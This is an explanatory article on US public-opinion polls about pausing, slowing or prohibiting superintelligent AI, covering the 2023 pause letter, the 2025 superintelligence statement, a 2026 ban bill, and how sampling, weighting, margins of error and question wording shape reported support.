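# Polling on pausing, slowing or prohibiting the development of superintelligent AI

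## What the polls ask about and how a survey measures support

Since spring 2023, pollsters have asked the public, mostly in the United States, whether companies should stop or slow work on the most capable AI systems. Many questions concern superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best human performance at nearly all mental tasks. Several large companies have said they intend to build it. Results vary widely between polls, partly because the proposals differ and partly because pollsters differ in how they recruit respondents and what they tell them before asking.

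### The letter, the statement and the bill

Most of the questions go back to three documents. The oldest is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has worked on extreme risks from new technology since 2014. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. They wanted a public, verifiable pause that included every key developer, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange one quickly. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. Work on less powerful systems could continue, since the signatories wrote that they did not mean "a pause on AI development in general". Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatures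 in the first days, including those of Elon Musk and the Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak, and the total later passed 31,000.

In October 2025 the institute's Statement on Superintelligence instead called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is a "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, as well as "strong public buy-in". The statement sets no time limit, refers to no existing model, and names no one to judge whether scientists agree. The condition about the public gives polling an unusual role, since a survey is the obvious way to check whether it has been met. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), a press release that the institute has re-posted since the launch, quotes one signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, as saying that the proposal is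 "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate) is a bill in the US Congress, not a law. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas unveiled it on September 23, 2026. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sanders' office, the sponsors promised to "permanently ban" superintelligence and to "temporarily pause" advanced AI development until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence has written safety rules. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. An Associated Press report in Fortune, *It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down'* (2026), said the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

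The bill's scope is open to dispute. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems, but also pointed to its ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive humans or modify their own functions. Reason's critical reading of the text, *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), notes that any one of six listed traits is enough to make a system illegal. One is the ability to automate AI research, which the sponsors have said today's models can do. If Reason is right, the ban would cover systems that companies already run, which are probably not what respondents picture when they hear "superintelligence".

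The definitions differ too. Hardin's press release describes superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. A poll that the institute released alongside the statement described "superhuman AI" as significantly exceeding the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary of the bill, defines superintelligence more broadly, as systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks or that could disempower humanity. AI that only matches human performance is closer to expert-level AI, which the institute's poll covered separately and defined as autonomous AI that performs as well as skilled human experts across many tasks. A percentage in favor of banning "superhuman AI" therefore does not measure support for the bill.

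### Pause, slowdown, conditional ban, permanent ban

A person can consistently support one of these four proposals and oppose another. The sample questions below are illustrations, not wordings from a particular poll.

| Proposal | What it means | A question that asks about it |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | A halt to some or all advanced AI development, for a fixed time or until a condition holds | Should AI companies stop training more powerful systems for six months? |
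| Slowdown | Development continues at a lower speed, by rules or by choice | Should AI companies develop new systems more slowly than they do now? |
| Conditional ban | A prohibition that lasts until a stated condition holds, such as proof of safety | Should the law prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that people can control it? |
| Permanent ban | A prohibition with no condition for lifting it | Should the law prohibit superintelligence for good, whatever scientists conclude about its safety? |

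Someone who likes today's chatbots but never wants AI smarter than people could support the permanent ban and oppose the pause. Someone who thinks regulators need time to catch up might support the pause and oppose the ban. Someone who wants a slowdown wants development to continue, but a pause would stop it, at least for a while.

A pause and a conditional ban are more alike than the table suggests. A pause "until safety is proven" would end on the same kind of condition as the ban in the 2025 statement. The two usually differ in what they target. A pause stops work that companies are doing now, and may be voluntary, whereas a conditional ban forbids a kind of system and leaves other work alone. Pollsters do not always use the terms this way.

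Real questions also mix the proposals. In the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), one option was "slow, heavily regulated" development, which leaves no clear answer for a respondent who wants heavy regulation but not slow development. The institute's headline figure for superhuman AI, 64%, combines people who would allow it once it is proven safe with people who would never allow it. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reported these groups separately, at 34% and 30%. A yes-or-no question about the Sanders–Casar bill would have a similar difficulty, because the bill combines a permanent ban on one kind of system with a pause on another.

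### Where the respondents come from

A survey of one or two thousand people can represent some 260 million American adults only if people's opinions have little effect on whether they are included. Pollsters recruit respondents in three main ways, and the differences between these methods matter more than the number of interviews.

For a probability panel, the pollster picks households at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population, so that every household on the list has a known chance of selection. The AP-NORC Center, a joint venture of the Associated Press and the research organization NORC at the University of Chicago, uses such a panel. AP-NORC's *Survey Methodology* (2026), which covers a July 2026 poll, reports that the list includes about 97% of US households. Recruiters approach the chosen households by mail, email, telephone and in person. People cannot sign themselves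 up, but they can decline, and most do. Of the chosen households, 24.9% joined the panel, and 29.7% of the members invited to the July survey completed it. Multiplying the two gives a response rate of 7.4%. Random selection therefore guards against bias in who is invited, but it cannot guarantee that the people who take part resemble those who don't.

Members of an opt-in panel volunteer, often for small rewards, and the pollster then adjusts the sample to resemble the population. These panels are cheaper and faster, and much of the polling on AI uses them. The adjustment works well if volunteers resemble non-volunteers who share traits such as age, education and politics. There is some reason to doubt this for polls on AI, because people who take online surveys for rewards may well be more comfortable with new technology than other people, and adjusting for age and education may not remove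 that difference.

The Future of Life Institute's autumn 2025 poll is harder to classify. Bryson Gillette, the firm that ran it, reports in *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) that it interviewed 2,000 adults online, reaching them by text message and through a panel. The firm says it selected all respondents at random but does not say from what list.

Respondents to a self-selected reader poll choose to take part instead of being sampled. Live Science, a science news site, ran one in September 2025. Afifi-Sabet, in *Do you think we should stop the progress of AI*, invited readers to vote after a short introduction that ended by asking whether to stop AI before it can "snuff us out at the snap of its fingers". Of the 1,787 responses, 46% were for stopping AI development now, 30% were for delaying it until proper safeguards exist, and 9% held that the benefits outweigh the risks, according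 to the site's report, *There's no shoving that genie back in the bottle*. Many professional polls interview fewer people, but these voters were Live Science readers who had opened an article about AI threatening the species. Readers without a strong view had little reason to take part, so the 46% cannot be generalized to Americans, or even to the site's own readership.

### Weighting and the margin of error

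Even a good panel has too many people from some groups and too few from others, and pollsters correct for this by weighting the answers. Suppose half the people who answer a poll are college graduates, while graduates make up 35% of all adults. The pollster counts each graduate as 0.7 of a person (35 divided by 50) and everyone else as 1.3 (65 divided by 50). If 50% of the graduates and 70% of the others support a pause, the raw result is 60% and the weighted result is 63%. Real polls adjust for several traits at once. AP-NORC uses age, gender, region, race and ethnicity, education and vote in the 2024 presidential election.

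Weighting makes a poll less precise because the result depends more on which people with large weights happened to be interviewed. A standard approximation for the number of unweighted interviews that would be equally precise is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of the squared weights. For the invented poll, that is 1,000,000 divided by 1,090, so the 1,000 weighted interviews are as precise as about 917 unweighted ones. Statisticians call the ratio of 1,000 to 917, here 1.09, the design effect.

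The margin of error expresses, in percentage points, how far a poll result is likely to be off because of chance in who was sampled. For a simple random sample of n people, the usual formula at the 95% confidence level is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share who gave a particular answer. Pollsters usually set p at one half, which gives the largest margin and simplifies the formula to 0.98/√n. If chance were the only source of error and a pollster repeated the survey many times, about 95 in 100 results would fall within that margin of the true figure.

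For example, AP-NORC's September 2026 poll, summarized in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), is based on 2,140 interviews. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of error of 0.98/√2,140, or about 2.1 percentage points. AP-NORC reports 2.9 points because it includes the design effect in its margins. The poll is therefore as precise as a simple random sample of about 1,140 people, or (0.98/0.029)², and its design effect is about 1.9 (2,140/1,140).

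For the institute's poll, Bryson Gillette reports a margin of 2.2 points on 2,000 interviews, which matches the simple formula, 0.98/√2,000. The firm weighted its sample, but the published margin doesn't account for the weighting. That is the only reason the poll looks more precise than AP-NORC's, which had more interviews. With AP-NORC's design effect, the institute's margin would be about 3.0 points. Bullfinch Group's *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) gives 2.19 points for its 2,000 adults, which also matches the simple formula to two decimals. Other pollsters do account for weighting in online samples. The Economist/YouGov (2025) reported 3.4 points for 1,656 adults, where the formula gives 2.4. A later poll for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026) has a margin of 4.7 points on 1,004 likely voters, where the formula gives 3.1. Imagining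 the Digital Future (2025), a research center at Elon University, prints the design effect itself, which is the most helpful practice because readers can then check the arithmetic.

An extra point in the margin of error rarely changes whether a proposal has majority support when support is well above 50%, but it matters more in comparisons. The margin on the difference between two separate polls is larger than the margin on either poll. If each has a margin of 2.9 points, the margin on the difference is the square root of 2.9² + 2.9², or 4.1 points, so a rise from 60% to 63% could easily be chance. Results for parties and other subgroups are also less certain than the overall result. In AP-NORC's July poll, the margin was 3.7 points overall, 5.4 for Democrats, 6.0 for Republicans and 8.2 for independents.

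The margin of error doesn't account for a leading question, or for a sample that differs from the public in ways the weights miss. Applying the formula to Live Science's 1,787 responses gives a margin of 2.3 points, but that figure doesn't show how close the result is to public opinion.

### Who paid, and what respondents heard

Readers can check a poll in its topline, the published table of exact question wordings and overall percentages. A good topline also names the funder. The opening page of AP-NORC (2026), which covers a June 2026 poll, lists the funders, the interview dates, the number of adults and the margins for each party. A sponsor chooses which questions to ask, what comes before them and which result goes in the headline. Funding by an advocacy group does not make a poll wrong, however, and the Future of Life Institute has published more detail than many sponsors do.

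A press release does not show the order in which questions were asked. The Bullfinch topline, which the advocacy group Demand Progress has posted, shows that respondents first had to say whether AI could become dangerous, for instance by developing biological or nuclear weapons or blackmailing users. They had those dangers fresh in mind when they answered the next question, which was whether companies should have to prove their systems safe before release.

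Headline claims can also differ from what respondents said. In Hardin's press release, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, says that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". That figure counts everyone except the 5% who chose development "as quickly as possible". In Bryson Gillette's report, 16% of adults would let companies develop superhuman AI either as quickly as possible or through normal business processes. The 95% therefore includes roughly one adult in ten who would accept ordinary commercial development.

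## Measuring support for a six-month pause

Polling on the March 2023 letter began within days of its release. On April 3, YouGov (2023), a polling company that runs a large opt-in panel, asked 20,810 US adults about it. Respondents first read that "more than 1,000 technology leaders" had recently signed an open letter asking researchers to pause "certain large-scale AI systems" for at least six months, citing "profound risks to society and humanity". YouGov then asked whether they would "support or oppose a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". Of the respondents, 69% supported it (41% strongly and 28% somewhat), 13% opposed it and 18% were not sure.

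Respondents had heard only the signatories' case for a pause, and they had just answered a question about whether AI would overtake human intelligence. After criticism of the poll on social media and in the press, YouGov ran a second one to find out how much this had affected the answers.

### Three wordings in one poll

In a split-ballot experiment from April 7 to 11, YouGov asked each of 1,000 adult citizens one of three versions of the question, chosen at random. Because of the random assignment, a large enough difference between the groups' answers can be attributed to the wording.

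YouGov asked one group about a six-month pause without mentioning the letter, and 57% supported a pause while 22% opposed it. YouGov reused the April 3 wording for a second group, which split 61% to 19%. A third group saw that wording plus critics' reply that the letter exaggerated the risks and threatened research that could "create enormous social and economic benefits", and split 60% to 20%. YouGov concluded that wording seemed to have little effect, at least for the versions it tried.

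(Some later reports give 58% and 23% for the bare question. The likely reason is rounding. Shares of 35.6% and 21.6% round to 36% and 22%, which add up to 58%, but the true sum is 57.2%.)

YouGov's conclusion is reasonable, but the experiment was small. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 333 people. Before weighting, that gives a margin of error of 5.4 points for each group and 7.6 points for the difference between any two. Weighting widens these margins. YouGov's *Views on AI* (2023), a poll of 2,000 citizens that June, lists a standard deviation of 0.627 for its weights, which implies a design effect of 1 + 0.627², or 1.39. If the April weights were similar, the margin on the difference was about 9 points. The largest difference YouGov saw was 4 points. So the experiment makes a very large wording effect unlikely, but it can't distinguish a modest effect from none. A pollster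 who wants a margin of 4 points on the difference between two wordings needs about 1,200 respondents for each, before allowing for weighting.

The more surprising result is the drop from 69% to 61% between two polls that the same company ran in the same month with identical wording. That difference is twice the largest gap between the company's three wordings, and chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large, since the margin on this comparison is about 6 points. The polls did differ in several ways. Respondents to the second considered AI alongside eight other threats to human survival, including nuclear weapons and an alien invasion, before they reached the question about a pause. The second poll also came several days later, when the letter was less fresh. It covered only citizens, though that can hardly explain much, because nearly all adults are citizens. It is hard to say which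 of these differences mattered.

### The summer polls

YouGov's June poll again asked the question without mentioning the letter and found 56% in support (30% strongly, 26% somewhat), 20% opposed and 23% not sure. With this wording, support changed little over the summer. YouGov reported 57% in support in late August and noted that the figure had been similar in April and June.

AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023), a blog post from a research project on the future of AI, gives a much higher figure for August, with 58% strongly and 22% somewhat in support, or 80% altogether. The project's longer list of polls, *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), which it updated until January 2024, gives 36% strongly and 22% somewhat in support for the same poll, with 19% opposed.

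The list is almost certainly right. Its figures add up to 58%, close to YouGov's own 57%, and leave 23% unsure, the same as in June. The blog post's figures would leave 1% unsure, apparently because someone typed the total where the "strongly" share belonged. The result comes from YouGov's poll of August 21 to 27 and is based on all 1,000 adult citizens surveyed.

It is less clear what the 57% wanted to pause. The letter was about training systems more powerful than GPT-4, but YouGov asked about "some kinds" of AI development, which left respondents to decide which kinds. In the August poll, 60% were very concerned about deepfakes, and someone who wanted a pause on deepfake tools could reasonably have answered yes. Support was much lower for a broader measure. When the firm Public First asked in March 2023 about banning new research into AI, 24% called it a good idea and 48% a bad one, according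 to AI Impacts. A ban is also harsher than a six-month pause, so scope alone can't explain the difference. Still, the YouGov figure is better evidence of a general wish for caution than of support for what the letter proposed.

### Why Rethink Priorities found 51%

On April 14, three days after YouGov's second poll closed, the think tank Rethink Priorities began asking the public its own version of the question. Elsey and Moss (2023), in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, used the answers of 2,444 adults to estimate that 51% of the population supported a pause, 25% opposed it, 20% were neutral and 4% didn't know.

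They had changed what respondents read in two ways. They wrote that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, instead of more than 1,000, because respondents who see a long list of eminent signatories can guess which answer the pollster hopes for. They also added a short statement of the opposing view from "other technology leaders". They thought this more neutral framing may explain why support was lower than in YouGov's polls.

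This explanation has some merit. YouGov's third version set more than 1,000 technology leaders against unnamed "critics", while Rethink Priorities' version described technology leaders disagreeing with each other, which gives a respondent less reason to defer to the signatories. But 60% of YouGov's respondents who read an objection still supported the pause, only one point less than among those who did not read one. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because an experiment with a 9-point margin of error could easily have missed an effect of several points.

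The answer options also differed. YouGov offered two degrees of support, two of opposition, and "not sure". Rethink Priorities also offered a neutral answer. This could have drawn only a few people away from "somewhat support", because 24% took neither side in the Rethink Priorities poll, compared with 20% for YouGov's version with the critics. The neutral answer also doesn't explain why opposition was five points higher in the Rethink Priorities poll.

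Elsey and Moss recruited their sample through Prolific, an online platform whose members take surveys for pay. They paid about 93 cents for roughly five minutes, and they advertised the study only as a survey about current attitudes so that people with a special interest in AI wouldn't seek it out. They set no quotas, but corrected the sample afterwards with multilevel regression and poststratification. They first used a statistical model to estimate how answers vary with age, sex, race, education, income, party and state. They then used the model to predict how people with each combination of these traits would answer, and averaged the predictions, weighting each by how common that combination is in the population.

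Like ordinary weighting, this adjustment may not correct for a greater liking for technology among people who take online surveys, and there is some evidence that the sample was unusually optimistic. Elsey and Moss estimated that 48% of adults expected more good than harm from AI, while 31% expected more harm. In YouGov's June poll, 29% described AI's effects on society as positive and 35% as negative. The questions differed, so the comparison is rough. But Elsey and Moss also found that people who expected more good than harm were especially likely to oppose a pause, so an optimistic sample would lower measured support, as they observed.

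Infrequent internet users tended to be more concerned about AI than frequent ones, but weighting for internet use barely changed the estimates. This is some reassurance that internet use did not bias the estimates much, but less reassurance about bias from attitudes to technology in general.

The difference in samples seems to explain the gap between 51% and 60% at least as well as the difference in wording, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of a balanced question. To separate the two, a pollster would have to randomly assign respondents in one sample to either question, with the same answer options.

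### How the same opinions can produce 51% or 69%

The Sentience Institute, a nonprofit that studies attitudes toward AI systems and other nonhuman minds, reported much higher support. Its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey tracks attitudes toward AI over time and is designed to represent the US population. In a 2023 supplement on AI safety, 69% of respondents supported a six-month pause and 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans. AI Impacts lists the survey with 1,169 responses.

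The gap between 69% support in AIMS and 51% in Rethink Priorities' survey may reflect how people with no firm view were counted, rather than a difference in opinion. In the Rethink Priorities survey, by Elsey and Moss, 24% chose a neutral answer or "don't know". If those options had not been offered and these people had divided in the same proportion as everyone else, support would have been 51/(51 + 25), or 67%. Leaving them out of the base gives the same figure. If the AIMS total comes from a scale without a neutral point, or excludes people with no opinion, the two results could describe nearly the same public.

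The last column of the table applies this calculation to each of the polls. The "neither" column combines neutral and unsure answers.

| Poll (2023) | Respondents | What they read first | Support | Oppose | Neither | Support among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 3 | 20,810 adults | The letter and its fears | 69% | 13% | 18% | 84% |
| YouGov, April 7–11 | About 333 citizens | Nothing about the letter | 57% | 22% | 21% | 72% |
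| YouGov, April 7–11 | About 333 citizens | The letter and its fears | 61% | 19% | 20% | 76% |
| YouGov, April 7–11 | About 333 citizens | The letter, its fears and critics' reply | 60% | 20% | 20% | 75% |
| Elsey and Moss, April 14 | 2,444 adults | "Some" leaders for, "other" leaders against | 51% | 25% | 24% | 67% |
| YouGov, June 1–5 | 2,000 citizens | Nothing about the letter | 56% | 20% | 23% | 74% |

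YouGov's first poll and AIMS both have a headline figure of 69%, but the two figures may not be comparable. YouGov's 69% is a share of all respondents, including the 18% who were not sure. Among those who took a side, it was 84%. A comparison of pause polls should therefore include the shares opposed and undecided as well as the share in support. The last column assumes that people with no opinion would split like the rest, which is not known.

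### Who supported the pause

Support for the pause exceeded opposition in every group Elsey and Moss examined. Women were more favorable than men, who were about one and a half times as likely to oppose it. The oldest age group was the most favorable.

YouGov's June poll shows the same pattern in more detail. Women supported the pause by 59% to 14%, and men by 53% to 27%. People aged 65 and over supported it by 61% to 11%, and those under 30 by 47% to 29%. Men and women differed more in opposition than in support, because more women were unsure.

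The age pattern is odd if support for a pause comes mainly from fear of superhuman AI. In YouGov's second April poll, 60% of adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race, compared with 30% of those 65 and over. So the age group most worried about extinction was the least keen on a pause. Elsey and Moss similarly found that women favored the pause more than men did, even though women were more doubtful that AI would ever become more intelligent than people. Older people and women may have had other reasons for caution, such as jobs, privacy or a general distrust of new technology.

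Elsey and Moss fitted a regression model that controlled for age, sex, race, region, education, income and party, then varied one belief at a time while holding the others at their median. People who expected more harm from AI, worried about it more, or thought extinction within 50 years more likely were more inclined to support a pause. The clearest predictor of opposition was the expectation that AI would do more good, or much more good, than harm. These associations come from a single survey and don't show that changing someone's mind about the benefits of AI would change their view of a pause.

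The two pollsters found different results by party. Elsey and Moss found no difference in support by political identity, although Democrats were more favorable than others to federal regulation of AI. They suggest that respondents may have pictured a pause that companies impose on themselves. (The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, asked about a "legally enforced" pause in July 2023 and found 49% in support.) In YouGov's June poll, 63% of Republicans and 53% of Democrats supported a six-month pause. The gap was wider by past vote, with support from 70% of Trump's 2020 voters and 57% of Biden's. Both gaps exceed the margin of error, even after allowing for weighting.

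In YouGov's second April poll, people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least as likely as Americans overall to support a pause. They were also more likely to oppose one, because far fewer of them were unsure.

### After 2023

It is unclear how much support a six-month pause would get now. The toplines for YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (March 2024) and *Artificial Intelligence* (March 2025) contain no question about a pause. YouGov may still have asked about one, since it left 62 questions out of the first topline and 103 out of the second. Some newer polls on halting AI replace the fixed period with a condition, such as proof of safety in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll.

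The public has since become more likely to use AI and to want it more regulated. In June 2023, 42% of citizens told YouGov that they never used AI tools. In YouGov's *AI* (2026), a survey from spring 2026, 26% said the same. Between March 2024 and spring 2026, the share who wanted AI to be more regulated rose from 67% to 75%, which is more than chance would easily produce. The share who expected AI to have negative effects on society went from 42% to 46%, which could well be chance.

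A pause might be more popular today than in 2023, since support for regulation has grown, but this is a guess, because someone can want stricter rules so that development can continue. Wider use of AI might also give more people a firm view without favoring either side, if new users resemble the frequent users of 2023. The best test would be to repeat YouGov's bare question with identical wording and answer options, before any question about the dangers of AI. In the June 2023 topline, it comes directly after a question about the risk of extinction, which may have raised support even for the plainest wording.

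## Measuring whether people want AI to develop more slowly

The evidence on the speed of AI development is more recent than the evidence on a six-month pause. Pollsters have asked about three different things, though news reports tend to sum up the results as a public wish for AI to slow down. Some pollsters ask respondents to judge whether AI is moving too fast now, and some ask for their preference on whether companies should slow down. Others ask a trade-off question, which makes respondents choose between two goals, such as keeping safety rules and developing AI quickly.

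Someone can think AI is moving too fast and still oppose a slowdown, perhaps because they doubt a government could manage one well. Someone else may be happy with the current speed but willing to accept slower development for the sake of safety rules.

### Whether AI is moving too fast

AP-NORC ran the latest of these polls from September 24 to 28, 2026. Labow reports that 64% of adults said AI technology in the US was developing too quickly and 8% said too slowly. Another 27% thought the pace was about right, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), a copy of the Associated Press story.

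Earlier polls from 2026 gave similar figures. In January, about 6 in 10 registered voters told Fox News (2026) that the use of AI was moving too quickly. In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the figure at 63% of all adults. The Economist/YouGov (2026) found 71% in early May, and a second poll by The Economist/YouGov (2026) found 65% three weeks later.

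The only figure from 2023 is 49%, from the AIMS safety supplement, which Sentience Institute's *Public Opinion on AI Safety* summarizes. (The supplement had 1,099 respondents. The 1,169 that AI Impacts lists is probably the size of the main AIMS survey that year.)

| Poll | Dates | Respondents | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure | Too fast, among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
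| AIMS, Sentience Institute | June–July 2023 | 1,099 adults | 49% | 30% | 2.5% | 19% | 60% |
| Fox News | January 23–26, 2026 | 1,005 registered voters | 6 in 10 | 3 in 10 | 6% | Few | About 62% |
| Pew Research Center | February 17–23, 2026 | US adults | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% | 75% |
| The Economist/YouGov | May 9–11, 2026 | 1,549 adult citizens | 71% | 27% | 2% | Not offered | 71% |
| The Economist/YouGov | May 29–June 1, 2026 | 1,604 adult citizens | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% | 74% |
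| AP-NORC | September 24–28, 2026 | 2,140 adults | 64% | 27% | 8% | Almost none | 65% |

Pew's 63% and AP-NORC's 64% are not directly comparable, because 16% of Pew's respondents chose "not sure", whereas nearly everyone in AP-NORC's poll took a side. Among the 84% of Pew's respondents who took a side, 75% said "too quickly" (63 divided by 84).

As with the pause polls, this calculation assumes that unsure people would divide like everyone else. The figure would be 63% if they had all called the pace about right and 79% if they had all called it too quick. AP-NORC's 64% falls inside that range, so the two polls can't show whether opinion moved between February and September.

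YouGov's two polls in May give some idea of how unsure people answer when they have to choose. The polls covered the same population three weeks apart, but only the later one offered "don't know". The share answering "too fast" was 6 points lower in the later poll, and the share answering "about right" was 5 points lower. Taken at face value, this means that unsure people split about evenly between those two answers, instead of three to one like the other respondents. If Pew's unsure respondents split the same way, its figure would be about 71% without a "not sure" option.

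This comparison is only a rough guide, because the margin of error on the difference between two polls of this size is about 5 points and the wording changed from "How do you feel about the pace at which AI is advancing?" to "Do you think AI is advancing too quickly or too slowly?" Among people who took a side, the share worried about the pace was slightly higher in the later poll. But YouGov (2026) reported the later result alongside the earlier 71%, which it described as the answer to "a similar question", and a reader who saw only those two percentages could easily conclude that worry had eased within a month.

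The share of people who say AI is developing too slowly also varies, from 1% or 2% in the Pew and YouGov polls to 6% for Fox News and 8% for AP-NORC. The lack of a "not sure" option can't fully explain the difference, because YouGov's early May poll lacked one too. AP-NORC and Fox News seem to have asked about AI in the United States, and YouGov about AI in general, so some respondents may have thought the question was whether the country is keeping up. AP-NORC and Fox News also interviewed some people by telephone, which YouGov did not.

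### Party and age

In AP-NORC's poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too quickly, a gap of 22 points. YouGov had found much smaller gaps in the spring, with 77% and 68% in early May and 71% and 66% three weeks later (YouGov, 2026). Sampling error probably can't explain all of the difference between the two pollsters' gaps.

Republicans may have changed their minds over the summer. Fortune reports that by the time of AP-NORC's poll, some heads of AI companies had called for a slowdown and President Trump had pushed back against the idea. Another possible explanation is that the question mentioned the United States, which may have made more Republicans than Democrats think of competition with other countries. Pollsters would have to repeat one of the two questions to tell these explanations apart.

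Unsure respondents can distort comparisons between groups. In the later YouGov poll, independents were the political group least likely to say AI was developing "too quickly", at 59%, but only 19% called the pace about right and about a fifth had no opinion. Among respondents with an opinion, about 75% of independents said "too quickly", compared with about 69% of Republicans.

Differences by age are harder to interpret. In YouGov's early May poll, 79% of people aged 65 and over said AI was moving too fast, compared with 64% of adults under 30. Fox News found the same pattern in January. The Associated Press reports the reverse for September, with people under 30 expressing more concern than people 60 or older. This could reflect a real shift in opinion. Gallup (2026), which has asked the same question every year since 2023, found that the share of 18- to 29-year-olds who think AI does more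 harm than good rose from 36% in 2025 to 47% in 2026, the largest rise of any age group.

### What has changed since 2023

The fairest comparison is between the polls that let people say they were unsure. Among these, the share rose from 49% in AIMS in 2023 to 63% for Pew and 65% for YouGov in 2026, far more than chance would produce. AP-NORC's 64% is weaker evidence of a rise, because the AIMS figure could have been anywhere from 49% to 68% if its unsure respondents had been forced to choose.

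Even the fairest comparison uses polls from different organizations, with different wordings and samples. Among people who took a side, the 2026 polls alone range from about 62% to 75%, so differences between pollsters could explain much of the apparent rise since 2023.

Repeating a question in the same form measures change more reliably, but none of the 2026 polls repeats the AIMS question. Some pollsters have repeated related questions. Fox News (2025) reports that 56% of registered voters were extremely or very concerned about AI in May 2023 and 63% in December 2025. The margin of error on that difference is about 5 points, because Fox asked only half its sample the question in 2023. General anxiety doesn't seem to explain the rise, since concern about inflation stayed at 90% over the same period and concern about climate change went from 56% to 58%.

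Napolitan News Service (2025) has asked registered voters three times whether AI programs like ChatGPT are good or bad for America. In June 2023, 35% said good and 34% said bad. "Good" led by 20 points in July 2025, but by only 1 point that December, at 41% to 40%. Between the first and last polls, each side gained 6 points, and the share who took neither side fell from about 31% to 20%. The first two polls alone would have suggested that AI was becoming much more popular.

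Gallup's yearly figures for young adults also moved in both directions. The share who saw more harm than good was 30% in 2023, 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026.

It is fairly safe to conclude from the repeated questions that voters have become somewhat more concerned about AI since 2023. The share who think AI is moving too fast has probably grown too, but there is no good estimate of how much.

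Asking people whether AI is developing faster than they expected doesn't measure whether they want it to slow down, because a person can be surprised by the speed of AI and pleased about it. In March 2026, 51% of Americans told Quinnipiac University (2026) that AI was developing faster than they had expected. Public First found 42% in March 2023, according to AI Impacts. Most of this increase again comes from a fall in the share of unsure respondents. Among people who gave an opinion, the share rose only from 51% to 53%.

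### Whether AI should be slowed down

The AI Policy Institute, the advocacy group that also asked about a legally enforced pause, published the most direct early evidence on slowing AI. YouGov interviewed 1,001 voters for the institute from July 18 to 21, 2023. *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, the institute's press release, reports that 72% preferred slowing down AI development and 8% preferred speeding it up. The institute also announced in the release that it would "advocate for a cautious approach", so it had a reason to put the largest numbers first.

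Published accounts of this result conflict. In one, 72% favored slowing down and 8% favored speeding up on a short question, compared with 72% and 15% on a longer, more detailed version. If those numbers are right, the extra detail didn't increase support for slowing down, but it led some undecided people to favor speeding up. AI Impacts lists the wordings and gives different numbers. After reading brief arguments, 82% chose "We should go slowly and deliberately" and 8% chose "We should speed up development". On a separate question, 72% wanted to "slow down the development and deployment" of AI and 12% wanted to develop and deploy it more quickly.

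The second account seems more likely. The magazine Humanist Perspectives also gives 82% for the institute's question. The press release may have paired the 72% from one question with the 8% from the other. It has at least one other mistake, giving the share who thought AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe as 83% at the top and 86% further down.

On either account, a large majority of voters chose slower over faster when those were the only choices. The wordings in AI Impacts' list also suggest that people are more willing to endorse care than a change of speed. Someone who thinks companies are already careful could agree with "slowly and deliberately", which describes a way of working, whereas "slow down" would require a change. The brief arguments might also have contributed to the 10-point difference.

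The same voters answered two stronger questions, and support fell further. All four results come from one sample, so differences in recruitment can't explain the decline.

| What the 1,001 voters considered, July 2023 | In favor | Against, or for more speed |
|---|---|---|
| Going "slowly and deliberately", after brief arguments | 82% | 8% |
| Slowing down development and deployment | 72% | 12% |
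| Whether it would be good if AI progress stopped or slowed significantly | 62% | 26% |
| A legally enforced pause on advanced AI research | 49% | 25% |

The formats differ, so the gaps between the rows are approximate. Support was about two-fifths lower when people were asked about a specific, compulsory measure than when they were asked about going slowly. Citing the 82% as evidence of support for a pause overstates that support by 33 points, based on the institute's data.

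None of these questions offered the current pace as an option. A Public First poll in March 2023 did, and 33% of its 2,052 respondents wanted to slow AI development, 39% wanted to continue at around the same pace and 11% wanted to accelerate, according to AI Impacts. Some of the difference between 33% and 72% may be due to the four months between the two polls, which included the open letter and much of the early news coverage of AI risk. But the middle option probably explains a large part of it, because many people who were content with the current pace would presumably choose "slow down" over "speed up" if they had to pick one.

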